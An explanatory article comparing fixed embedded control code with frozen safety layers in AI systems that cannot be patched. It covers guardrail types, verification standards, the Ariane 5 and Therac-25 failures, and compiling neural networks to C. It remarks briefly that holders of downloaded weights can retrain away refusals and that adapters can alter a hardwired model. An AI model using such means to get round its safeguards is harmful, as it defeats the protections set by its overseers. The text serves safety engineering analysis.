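# Fixed-hardware embedded control code as a model for frozen safety layers in AI systems that cannot be patched

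## What is fixed-hardware control code, and what is a frozen safety layer?

Embedded software controls machines that people do not usually think of as computers, such as washing machines, car brakes and pacemakers. Some of it never changes after the product leaves the factory. Certain AI systems are also impossible to repair after release, so whatever keeps them from doing harm has to be in place by then. A *frozen safety layer* is the part of an AI system that prevents harm and is locked at release.

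Engineers have decades of practice with control code that never changes, but it is an open question how much of that practice applies to neural networks. The comparison is a hypothesis to test point by point, and it may hold for some parts of an AI system but not others.

### Embedded software, firmware and bare-metal code

Most computers are embedded, meaning they are hidden inside other devices. According to the description of Edward Lee and Sanjit Seshia's textbook *Introduction to Embedded Systems* on EmbeddedRelated, they are hard to design mainly because they interact with physical processes. A mistake in a brake controller, unlike one in a word processor, can change how a car moves.

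Engineers often use *firmware* as a synonym for embedded software, but the word also has a narrower sense, which covers programs and data stored in the hardware's own memory. The most common definition in the glossary entry for *firmware* from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that nothing can modify them while the programs run. This still allows changes between runs, and another definition in the same entry says firmware is stored in flash memory, which a manufacturer can rewrite. TechTarget notes that firmware in read-only or one-time programmable memory cannot be updated at all.

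*Bare-metal code* is a program that runs directly on the processor, without an operating system. It starts when the power comes on and is usually the only program on the chip. The chip can be tiny, with 16 kilobytes of flash memory, 4 kilobytes of working memory and a processor running at 8 megahertz. Much embedded software is different; a router, for example, may have a full operating system and receive regular updates. The comparison with AI concerns small, fixed systems and three habits engineers follow when programming them.

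Programmers write fixed-hardware control code for one known circuit. They know, for example, which pin of the chip connects to a sensor and which to a heater, and every driver (the code that operates a particular piece of hardware) goes into the program at the factory.

They also strictly control anything a third party adds. For medical devices, the US regulator, the FDA, asks manufacturers that use third-party general-purpose software to explain how they stop the device from running programs outside its specification, such as by disabling USB ports and other inputs (*Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, 2023). Ideally, the device also checks the title, version and configuration of all its software at start-up, and if it finds the wrong software, it warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state. These are recommendations, and manufacturers may take another approach.

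Finally, they compile the safety logic into the same program as everything else. A buyer gets the machine's function and its protection together, if the manufacturer included the protection.

### A heater controller

A controller for a small electric heater shows all three habits. Its logic fits in a few lines (the temperatures, in degrees Celsius, are illustrative):

```
loop forever:
    t = read_sensor()
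    if t > 260 or t < 5:
        heater_off()
        halt()
    if t < target: heater_on()
    else:          heater_off()
```

On each pass the program reads the sensor. If the reading is above 260 or below 5, it cuts the power and stops for good. Otherwise it turns the heater on or off to hold the target temperature and begins again. The lower limit also guards against overheating, because a disconnected sensor typically produces a very low reading, and without the limit the program would respond by continuing to heat. Real firmware uses both limits too. Smoothieware's *Temperature control options*, a manual page for the firmware of 3D printers and similar machines, describes a maximum and a minimum threshold, and crossing either one puts the system into a halt state.

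The controller lacks much of what an ordinary computer contains. It has no scheduler, the part of an operating system that divides the processor's time among programs, so no other program can delay the temperature check. Nobody installs new drivers later, so the code that reads the sensor in ten years will be the code the manufacturer tested. With no network connection, its only input is the sensor. Because it has no update mechanism, any fault found after sale stays in every unit.

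The program does two jobs that safety engineers classify separately. IEC 60730, a safety standard for household electronic controls, sorts control functions into classes, including Class A, which nobody relies on for safety, and Class B, which prevents the equipment from operating unsafely. The chip maker Renesas gives a room thermostat as an example of Class A and a thermal cut-off as an example of Class B. Class A functions need no functional safety evaluation, according to the test laboratory Intertek (2026). In the listing above, the last two lines are the thermostat and the first `if` block is the cut-off. An evaluator would concentrate on the cut-off but would also have to check whether a fault in the thermostat could disable it, since both run on one processor. A developer who wants to freeze only the safety layer of an AI system needs a similar split, and has to check whether a fault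 in the rest of the system could disable that layer.

### Three kinds of AI safety layer

*Weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine what a neural network computes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists gpt-oss-120b, one of the company's downloadable models, at 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. The file is about four million times the size of the flash memory on the small chip described above. Much smaller networks do fit on embedded hardware. A developer ran a 28.9-million-parameter model on a microcontroller that costs about ten dollars, according to Killian's *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller* (2026). Size is only part of the difference, because an engineer can point to the line of code that holds the heater's limit, but no single weight plays that role in a network.

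A *guardrail* is a component outside the main model that checks or blocks its inputs, outputs or actions. Researchers disagree about whether learned classifiers count as external. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) separates intrinsic guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from external ones, which limit what it is able to do, and counts learned classifiers as intrinsic. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calls them external because they run as separate models. Both views have some merit, since a developer can lock a classifier separately from the main model, but the classifier is still a trained network with the weaknesses of one. When discussing a freeze, it is clearer to distinguish refusals trained into the main model's weights, separate classifiers, and fixed rules on actions.

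Refusals are trained into the model itself, so an installer cannot forget to add them. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, through deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. However, this training produces only a tendency to refuse. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the resulting guarantees as statistical rather than formal, partly because the training data cover only a sparse sample of possible interactions. A developer also cannot lock the refusals without locking the rest of the model, because they share their weights with everything else the model does.

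A separate classifier reads the text going into the model, the text coming out, or both. *Safety Beyond the Interface* describes an arrangement in which a prompt filter screens the user's message before it reaches the main model and a response filter screens the answer. Each filter requires an extra run of the guard model, and neither has access to the main model's internal state. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier of this type, sorts text into preset categories such as self-harm and hate speech. According to Ramnauth and colleagues, such classifiers appeal to developers partly because they are modular and easy to update. Freezing a classifier removes the second advantage, since its categories and training examples stay as they were on release day.

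Fixed rules on actions suit systems that act as well as write, such as an agent that makes payments. Ordinary code can block any payment above a set sum without interpreting any prose. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) places its controls between a model's proposed action and the business system that carries it out, and treats them as a complement to content filters. *Guardrails Between Agents* goes further and allows only checks that a program can always decide, with rules that always finish running.

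The heater's cut-off is closest to this last kind, because it compares a number with a limit regardless of why the heater is on. A check this simple has a limited scope, since nobody has a way to write "avoid medical advice" as a comparison of two numbers. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which guardrails offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement over a limited scope.

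Commercial products combine these kinds. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building safety checks around a language model, supports checks on inputs, dialogue, retrieved documents, executed actions and outputs. Ramnauth and colleagues note that many of the validators in such frameworks are themselves learned and make errors. A promise to freeze "the safety layer" of such a product means little unless someone lists the components it covers. An *update freeze* is therefore a technical or contractual commitment that a stated set of components will not change for a stated time.

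### Why a system may be beyond patching

Sometimes the developer has no connection to the system, as when somebody downloads gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and runs it on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release.

Lack of physical access can also prevent updates. Reaching a pacemaker's circuitry, for example, takes surgery. Unless the manufacturer built in a way to rewrite the program from outside the body, the program stays the same for the life of the device.

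A certified configuration can also block a patch that is technically easy. A manufacturer seeking permission to sell a medical device in the United States tells the FDA the version and patch level of any outside software in the device. Some later changes to that software require a new 510(k), the notification that manufacturers of many devices file before marketing them. A new review can remove this procedural barrier. Until then, the manufacturer is still responsible for the device's safety, even though it generally gives up control over the life cycle of the outside software.

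The last obstacle to patching is the chip itself. Taalas, a Toronto company that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026, builds the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into the transistors of its HC1 chip, so a finished chip cannot run any other model (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

### Unchanged, correct, and open to change by whom

Calling a safety layer "frozen" tends to obscure the differences between three questions: whether it has changed, whether it is correct, and who can change it.

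The heater example shows how the first two differ. Suppose the sensor falls out of the heater and hangs in the air. It still works, so it reports the temperature of the room, perhaps 23 degrees, which lies between the two limits. The program above would therefore leave the power on indefinitely. The heater could start a fire even if every bit of the firmware matched what the factory installed.

Marlin, an open-source firmware for 3D printers, has a further check for this case. Once the heater has reached its target temperature, the firmware halts the machine if the reading stays too far below the target for too long. One published configuration allows 4 degrees for 40 seconds. Anet originally shipped its A8 printer without such protection. Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway* reports that heaters running out of control have caused many fires, and names the A8 as the most notorious machine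 of its day. Anet later turned the protection on, which it could not have done if the first version had been frozen.

Full correctness may be impossible for an AI guardrail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string. It proves that a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A payment limit meets that condition. If a policy does not, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem gives no error rate, so an imperfect guardrail may still work well in practice.

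Ramnauth and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that the same reply may support one person and harm another, and that harm may build up over many exchanges that each look acceptable. The heater's limit does not go out of date, because plastic will melt at the same temperature in ten years, but a fixed rule about conversation has no such physical constant behind it. This is perhaps the most serious reason to doubt that the comparison holds for an entire safety layer, though it applies least to rules about actions.

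Whether a safety layer stays fixed also depends on who has access to it. Marlin's developers tell printer owners that they can tune the details of the heater protection if it raises errors, so it stays fixed only if the owner leaves it alone. OpenAI cannot alter a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, but anyone who holds the copy can retrain it, and the company warns that determined attackers could bypass the refusals that way. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, explains that the HC1, which holds a model's weights in silicon, supports fine-tuning through low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust the model's behaviour. The model's answers can therefore change while the transistors stay as the factory made them, so an update freeze has to cover what people can attach to the weights as well as the weights themselves.

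## How does embedded engineering make control code verifiable?

To verify a program, an engineer has to show that it meets its requirements in every situation that can arise. Engineers can't do this for most software because they can't list all those situations. Embedded engineers reduce the number of situations by restricting how they write a program, so that they can work out its memory use, running time and order of events in advance.

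### Requirements, memory and loops

The work begins with a written account of what the program must do. Without one, a tester can find out how the code behaves but not whether that behaviour is right. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Assessors using the CASS scheme's checklist for the software part of the standard (CASS, 2023) look for requirements that are precise, unambiguous and individually numbered, and that cover every mode of operation. They also look for evidence that any functions unrelated to safety cannot interfere with the safety functions. At SIL 4 the developer must specify the safety function with a formal (mathematical) method. For the heater controller described earlier, "prevent overheating" would fail such a review. "Cut the power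 within 12 milliseconds of the sensor passing 260 degrees" would do better because a tester can check it.

Control code is also easier to verify when its maximum memory use is known in advance. An ordinary program requests and releases memory as it runs. After months of this, the free memory may lie in pieces too small to use, and a request can fail at a moment that no test reproduced. In control code, programmers usually give every lasting variable a fixed place when they build the program, so they know the total before the device leaves the factory. The stack, which holds the temporary values of functions in progress, still grows and shrinks. To limit it, programmers avoid recursion, in which a function calls itself, and can then add up the memory needed by the deepest possible chain of calls. From these two figures, an engineer can tell whether the program fits in the chip's 4 kilobytes.

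A loop can keep a program from ever finishing its work, and no method can determine whether every possible program will finish (the halting problem). *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that real-time programmers avoid this problem by setting a maximum number of passes for each loop and either limiting recursion or not using it. The heater's outer loop runs forever on purpose, so the limit applies to the work inside one pass. Loops that wait for a sensor reading commonly lack such a limit. If the sensor breaks, the loop never ends and the temperature check never runs again. A bounded version stops after, say, 100 attempts and cuts the power.

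### A restricted language and automatic analysis

Most embedded programmers write in C, which leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest value a signed integer can hold. Two compilers may turn the same line into programs that behave differently. MISRA C, a set of rules that a motor-industry consortium first published in 1998, helps programmers avoid many such operations, which reduces doubt about whether the compiled program does what its author meant. It also bans recursion and requests for memory while the program runs. Developers may depart from many of the rules if they document the reason, so compliant code may still contain exceptions. C code generated from a neural network can follow the same rules, but they govern its arithmetic, not what the network has learned.

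A tool can check many of these rules by *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. A test runs the program on one value, such as a reading of 23 degrees, while a static analyser can cover a whole range, such as every reading from −40 to 400, and show that none of them overflows a variable. This removes some of the uncertainty about untested inputs. However, the analysis is approximate. Wilhelm and colleagues describe such analyses as sound but not necessarily complete, which means that an analyser may fail to establish something that is true. In practice, it raises alarms about errors that cannot occur, and an engineer has to argue for dismissing each one. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, described below, began with an argument of this kind.

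### A fixed schedule

A control program can also compute the right answer too late. To rule this out, engineers find each task's *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long it can take on a given processor, and fit the tasks into a repeating frame. Suppose the heater's controller has a frame of 10 milliseconds and three tasks. The safety check takes at most 2 milliseconds, the temperature regulation at most 3 and the display at most 1.5. They always run in the same order:

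```
0         2             5       6.5              10 ms
|  check  |  regulate   | display |     idle      | next frame
```

Together the tasks need 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 milliseconds, or 65% of the frame. The processor then idles until a timer starts the next frame. An engineer can also calculate the longest reaction time. In the worst case, the temperature passes the limit just after the check has read the sensor at the start of a frame. The next check begins 10 milliseconds later and takes at most 2, so the power goes off within 12 milliseconds. The tasks always run in the same order, so the engineer doesn't have to analyze what would happen if the display ran first.

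All of this depends on the three bounds being right. When Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed the field, most of industry obtained them by running the code on a selection of inputs and recording the longest time. That method generally underestimates the bound, since the selection may not include the slowest input. A safe bound requires analyzing every path through the code, combined with a model of the processor.

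On a simple chip, the timing model is easy to build. Each instruction takes the time given in the manual, and the bound for two pieces of code in sequence is the sum of their bounds. A cache, a small fast memory for recently used data and instructions, complicates this because the speed of one piece of code depends on what the previous piece left in the cache. Pipelines, which overlap the processing of successive instructions, have a similar effect. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude. An analyst also cannot simply assume the slowest case at each step. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, for example, finding an instruction in the cache sometimes makes the whole task slower, because the processor uses the time saved to fetch further instructions from the wrong branch of the program, and these push useful ones out of the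 cache.

Interrupts are signals that make the processor drop its current task and run other code, so the time needed in each frame also depends on how often they occur. If an interrupt routine takes 0.2 milliseconds, running it five times in a frame raises the total from 6.5 to 7.5 milliseconds. Running it twenty times raises the total to 10.5, and the frame overruns. The engineer therefore needs a limit on how often external events can trigger the interrupt. An operating system that switches between programs at varying moments makes the analysis even harder, because each switch can change both the order of events and the contents of the cache. All but one of the tools that Wilhelm and colleagues describe analyse tasks as if nothing interrupts them.

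Many certified systems do use operating systems. VxWorks 653 and INTEGRITY-178, for example, are aircraft operating systems that give each application its own time slots and memory region, and their vendors supply evidence for certification. Certification therefore does not require leaving out the operating system, though doing so spares the engineer from accounting for a large extra program.

### Test coverage and the record of the build

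Engineers still test the finished program, and they need a way to decide when they have tested enough. In civil aviation the main guidance is DO-178C, which assigns software to levels according to how serious a failure would be, with level A for the most serious. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the test coverage requirements in its predecessor, DO-178B, and DO-178C keeps these requirements. At levels A to C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.

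Level A software needs *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) as well. The tests must make every condition in a decision both true and false, and must show that each condition can affect the outcome independently of the others. The heater's safety check contains one decision with two conditions, and three tests are enough:

| Sensor reading | Above 260? | Below 5? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
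| 300 | yes | no | power off |
| 2 | no | yes | power off |
| 100 | no | no | continue |

The readings of 300 and 100 give different results, and only the answer about the upper limit differs between them. The readings of 2 and 100 do the same for the lower limit. A tester who wanted only to see both outcomes of the decision could stop after 300 and 100, but those two tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the lower limit.

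A decision with *n* inputs generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in the level A software of five airborne units. Most contained a single condition, but two contained 36 or more. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

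Coverage shows which code has never run during testing. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that testers should derive the tests from the requirements and use coverage only to find what the tests missed. Code that these tests never run may implement a function that no requirement calls for. Coverage is less helpful for finding missing requirements. For example, the three tests above would all pass on a heater whose sensor can fall out and hang in the air, and coverage would reveal no gap because the program contains no code for that case.

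Test results also apply to only one build, because a different compiler version or setting can produce different machine code from the same source. CASS therefore tells assessors to look for version control over the source code, the test results, any pre-existing components and the tools that built the program. The developer must be able to rebuild earlier versions, check the software's integrity when installing it, and keep master copies for as long as the released software is in operation. These records let an engineer confirm that a device in the field contains the tested program, and reproduce a fault that appears ten years later in a product that nobody can update.

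### Code that somebody else wrote

The methods so far assume that the developer knows how the code was developed, but software from elsewhere often comes without that history. The medical software standard IEC 62304 uses the term *software of unknown provenance* (SOUP) for such software. According to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*, SOUP includes existing components developed without adequate records, such as third-party and off-the-shelf software.

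A manufacturer may use such components in a medical device but has to do extra work, which depends on the software's safety class. MedDeviceGuide lists the main duties. The manufacturer names each component in the development plan and explains how it will manage the component's configuration and changes. It writes down what the device needs the component to do, which may be much less than the component can do. It also reviews the component's known bugs.

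Under IEC 61508, a developer can sometimes rely on a component's service history. A supplement to the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), sets out how developers may claim that existing software is "proven in use", but only for safety functions at SIL 1 or 2. Under DO-178C, which is stricter about missing records, off-the-shelf software in an aircraft must meet the same objectives as new software, and the applicant must fill any gaps in the evidence. Moving previously approved software to a different aircraft calls for reassessing whether the earlier approval still applies.

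All three allow reused code, but they require the developer to show more when using it. Suppose the heater's manufacturer buys a library to drive the display. The manufacturer must identify the version, state what the library must do, review its known faults and show that a failure in the library cannot delay the safety check or overwrite its data. It must repeat much of this for each new version. If it writes its own short display driver instead, it avoids most of these steps and has only the driver's few lines to verify. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) likewise concludes that rewriting software to get a clean and simple design may often be safer than reusing it. The saving is real only if someone verifies the new code, which has no service record.

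This habit is hard to carry over to AI. A neural network downloaded from another developer resembles software of unknown provenance, since the buyer rarely has full records of how it was trained. Few manufacturers can train their own language model instead, though they can write their own display driver in a week. If the safety layer consists of refusals in another developer's weights, the manufacturer cannot exclude the unknown part without discarding the safety layer.

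Excluding outside code also reduces the need for updates, which carry risks. The introduction to IEC 62304 (*Medical device software*, IEC, 2015) links many incidents in the field to servicing and maintenance, including inappropriate updates and upgrades. Freezing the code prevents incidents from inappropriate updates, but it also prevents repairs.

### A success: Paris Métro line 14

The strongest evidence that small, fixed safety functions can be made reliable comes from Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998 with safety software developed using the B method. Engineers using this method first describe in logic and set theory what the program must achieve. They then refine the description in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into ordinary code, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one.

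*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the line 14 software came to more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Nobody found a bug in it after the proof was completed, whether during validation, on-site testing or the following two decades of operation. The paper's four authors work for ClearSy, the company behind the main software tool for the B method, so they have an interest in its reputation, but more than twenty years of passenger service is still a long test of the software.

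Proof on this scale takes considerable labour. Lecomte and colleagues report that a typical train-control program, which triggers the emergency brake if a train goes too fast, generates about 23,000 *proof obligations*, or mathematical statements that must be proved. Software proves 83% of them automatically, and people prove the remaining 3,900 or so with its help. Engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to assist the proofs, and had to prove about 450 of those by hand. The same project contains about 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that are not critical to safety, which the proof does not cover.

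The proof also does not cover every part of the safety-critical system. Slides from Atelier B (2001) on choosing the B method limit its use to sequential code that nothing can interrupt, and exclude real-time behaviour and low-level system software. Engineers therefore still need the timing analysis described above. Lecomte and colleagues add that even software built with B cannot reach SIL 4 by itself, because the hardware that runs it can fail.

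Line 14 was also a favourable case because its designers could state its safety rules mathematically. Two trains must not occupy the same section of track, and a train's speed must stay below a curve calculated from the slopes ahead. The B method does not help with a rule that nobody can state mathematically, such as one against harmful advice.

### Two failures: Ariane 5 and Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

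The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same program and had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. The routine at fault aligned the unit before lift-off and had no use afterwards, but a requirement from Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight.

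The developers had examined every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, partly because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that those three values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Nothing indicates that anyone checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. Tests based on those requirements could have covered every line of the code without supplying the value that caused the failure. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

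The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. Leveson and Turner describe how AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing routines from an older machine.

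AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the calculation. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the company told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital returned the machine to service, and it overdosed another patient within days.

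The Therac-25 had no standard operating system. Its programmer had written a scheduler that could interrupt one task to run another, and the tasks shared data in memory without proper coordination. One task could therefore change a value after another task had read it but before that task acted on it. Such *race conditions* played an important part in the accidents. Running without a standard operating system did not prevent them, but a fixed schedule in which each task finishes before the next begins would have.

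The Therac-20 contained the software error behind the deaths in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks kept that error from injuring anyone, so years of safe use had revealed little about the code. As one of its corrections to the Therac-25, AECL added a simple, separate safety monitor, a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects a dangerous level of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as independent of the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

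Both failures involved code that had worked elsewhere. On Ariane 4 the trajectory kept the number small, and on the Therac-20 the interlocks caught the error. Verification applies only to one program, on one machine, under one set of assumptions about the world, and a change to any of these can invalidate it. An update freeze can keep the program and sometimes the machine the same, but it can't stop conditions in the world from changing.

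Reuse can succeed if engineers write down the assumptions and check them again. According to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024), Siemens has adapted the product first built for line 14 to many other metros, including line 4 in Paris. Every line has its own track layout, signals and slopes, which engineers supply to the software as data. Lecomte and colleagues report that checking 100,000 items of such data against 1,000 rules by hand usually took more than six months. Engineers now write the rules in the mathematical language of B, and a tool checks the data in minutes. Writing the rules takes longer and still requires people who understand railway signalling.

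## Can a neural network be compiled into fixed code without changing it?

A small neural network can be compiled into fixed code without changing it, apart from a rounding error that engineers can measure. Running a trained network is a long but simple calculation, and it suits the methods of embedded engineering better than much ordinary software does. But computers round numbers as they calculate, and each tool between the trained network and the finished chip may round them differently.

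### Why a trained network suits fixed code

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. To compute one neuron, the program starts with a constant (the bias), multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. A layer with 128 inputs and 64 neurons takes a few lines of C:

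```
for (i = 0; i < 64; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 128; j++)
        sum = sum + weight[i][j] * in[j];
    out[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

The layer performs 64 × 128 = 8,192 multiplications whatever the input. Its 8,192 weights and 64 biases take up about 33 kilobytes at four bytes each. Only the comparison with zero depends on the data. The code therefore has the bounded loops and known memory size that embedded programmers otherwise have to impose.

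In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), Pearce, Yang and colleagues used this property to build Keras2C, which turns a network trained in the Keras framework into C code that needs no operating system. One of their test networks steered a small racing car and had to respond every 100 milliseconds. For a 50-megahertz processor designed for predictable timing, they calculated a worst-case execution time of 82.83 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers, which store fractions as scaled integers. With floating-point numbers, the bound rose to 3,235 milliseconds because the time for floating-point operations is hard to predict, so they could not guarantee that the network would meet the deadline.

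They also compared Keras2C with TensorFlow Lite, a common tool for running networks on small devices, by running the same network a million times on a Raspberry Pi. TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster on average, but the slowest run matters more for a safety function, and TensorFlow Lite's slowest run took 2.27 milliseconds, against 1.40 for Keras2C.

### From training framework to binary

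Engineers usually convert a network to an exchange file and then to a C program before putting it on the chip. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) applies this process to two helicopter networks, one of which estimates the aircraft's weight.

First, an exporter writes the network to an exchange file, which lists the operations, the connections between them and the weights. The most widely supported format is ONNX. The exporter has to choose ONNX operations that match those of the training framework, but Valot and colleagues found that ONNX sometimes leaves out critical details of what an operation does. It also does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format. Valot and colleagues had to modify the exported files before the C generators would accept them. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous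 implementation* (2023) uses another format, NNEF, and writes each activation function as an explicit step rather than as part of another operation.

Next, a generator turns the file into C and sets the order of the additions and the method for approximating functions such as the exponential. Finally, a compiler turns the C into a binary, and may keep an intermediate result at extra precision or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The same C code can therefore give slightly different numbers on two chips. Valot and colleagues turned off the compiler's optimisations.

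Engineers also have to decide what counts as the correct output. In *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2026) compiled an object-detection network for an accelerator, a chip specialised in matrix arithmetic. Up to 35% of the output values differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the usual program for running ONNX files, mostly by one unit. ONNX Runtime had optimised one operation in a way that departs from ONNX's mathematical definition. When they wrote a reference program that follows the definition, the compiled network's output matched it bit for bit in ten simulated runs.

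A generator's default settings can also undermine a freeze. emmtrix maintains one that produces C for bare-metal systems. Once the weights exceed about 100 kilobytes, it puts them in a separate file that the program loads when it runs, so anyone locking the program must lock that file too. Its verification command compares the C program with ONNX Runtime, but if ONNX Runtime does not support the model, the command skips the comparison, gives only a warning, and still reports success to the build system.

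### ACETONE

ACETONE generates C code for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) introduced it because no accepted development process for machine learning provided the level of confidence that safety engineers normally require.

ACETONE, a tool developed by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reads a trained feed-forward network from an ONNX file or one of three other formats. It sorts the layers so that each one comes after those that supply its inputs, fills in a C template for each layer and writes the results in order as a single function. Each layer's output has a fixed place in memory. Users can choose between several algorithms for convolution, an operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. The example in the tool's repository feeds the same input to Keras and to the generated C, then compares the outputs.

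Engineers bound the running time with OTAWA, a tool that analyses the compiled code using a model of the processor. On a single core the layers run one after another, so the bound for the network is the sum of the bounds for its layers.

A single core may be too slow for a larger network. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides the layers among several cores. The extended tool assigns each layer to a core and sets the order in which the layers run before it generates any code. No layer can interrupt another. When one core needs a result from another, it waits until a flag in shared memory shows that the data are ready.

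On four cores, the time bound for an image classifier modelled on Google's GoogLeNet fell by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two early convolution layers that account for about 83% of the total did not run in parallel. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%. On a real four-core chip from Texas Instruments, the measured gain was 8% overall and 31% in the parallel part, where cores lost time waiting for each other to read data.

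These bounds estimate the gain from parallel code but do not guarantee a running time on the Texas Instruments chip. OTAWA has no model of that chip, so the engineers calculated the bounds for a different processor. Cores can also slow each other down when they use memory at the same time, and the engineers added a safety margin for this instead of analyzing it. In the measurements, the step that loads the input took more than three times as long with four cores as with one. A manufacturer with a strict deadline would need a timing model of its own chip that includes this interference.

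### Exact and approximate preservation

*Semantics preservation* means that the deployed code computes what the trained model computed, either exactly or within a stated error. In the exact form, the code and the model give identical bits for every test input. Valot and colleagues consider this a hard constraint, because the engineer would have to reproduce every rounding step of the training framework on a different chip.

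Under one proposed approximate standard, the deployed network may differ from the trained one as long as it still meets the same requirements. Suppose an estimate may be wrong by at most 1.0, and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 0.55. This leaves a margin of 0.45. If the deployed network's outputs stay within 0.45 of the trained network's, its error on that data cannot exceed 1.0. The engineer repeats this calculation for every requirement and uses the smallest margin.

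For the weight estimator, the smallest margin was 0.008. Valot and colleagues ran the network in several number formats and recorded the largest difference from the trained model:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded chip | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | no |
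| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

FP16 and BF16 take up the same space, but BF16 has a wider range and fewer significant digits. The 32-bit version used less than a ten-thousandth of the margin. ACETONE's code for the second helicopter network came equally close to the original. These results are good evidence that compiling a small network need not change it noticeably, but they come from a few thousand test inputs, and an untested input could produce a larger difference.

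A small numerical difference matters more when the output is a yes-or-no decision. An error of 0.0000007 in a helicopter's estimated weight is harmless, but if a filter blocks any text that scores 0.5 or more, the same error could let through a text that the original model would have scored just high enough to block.

### Why the order of additions matters

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the order of addition can change the result, unlike in ordinary arithmetic. For example, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Near 100 million, the format can represent only multiples of 8, so −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost.

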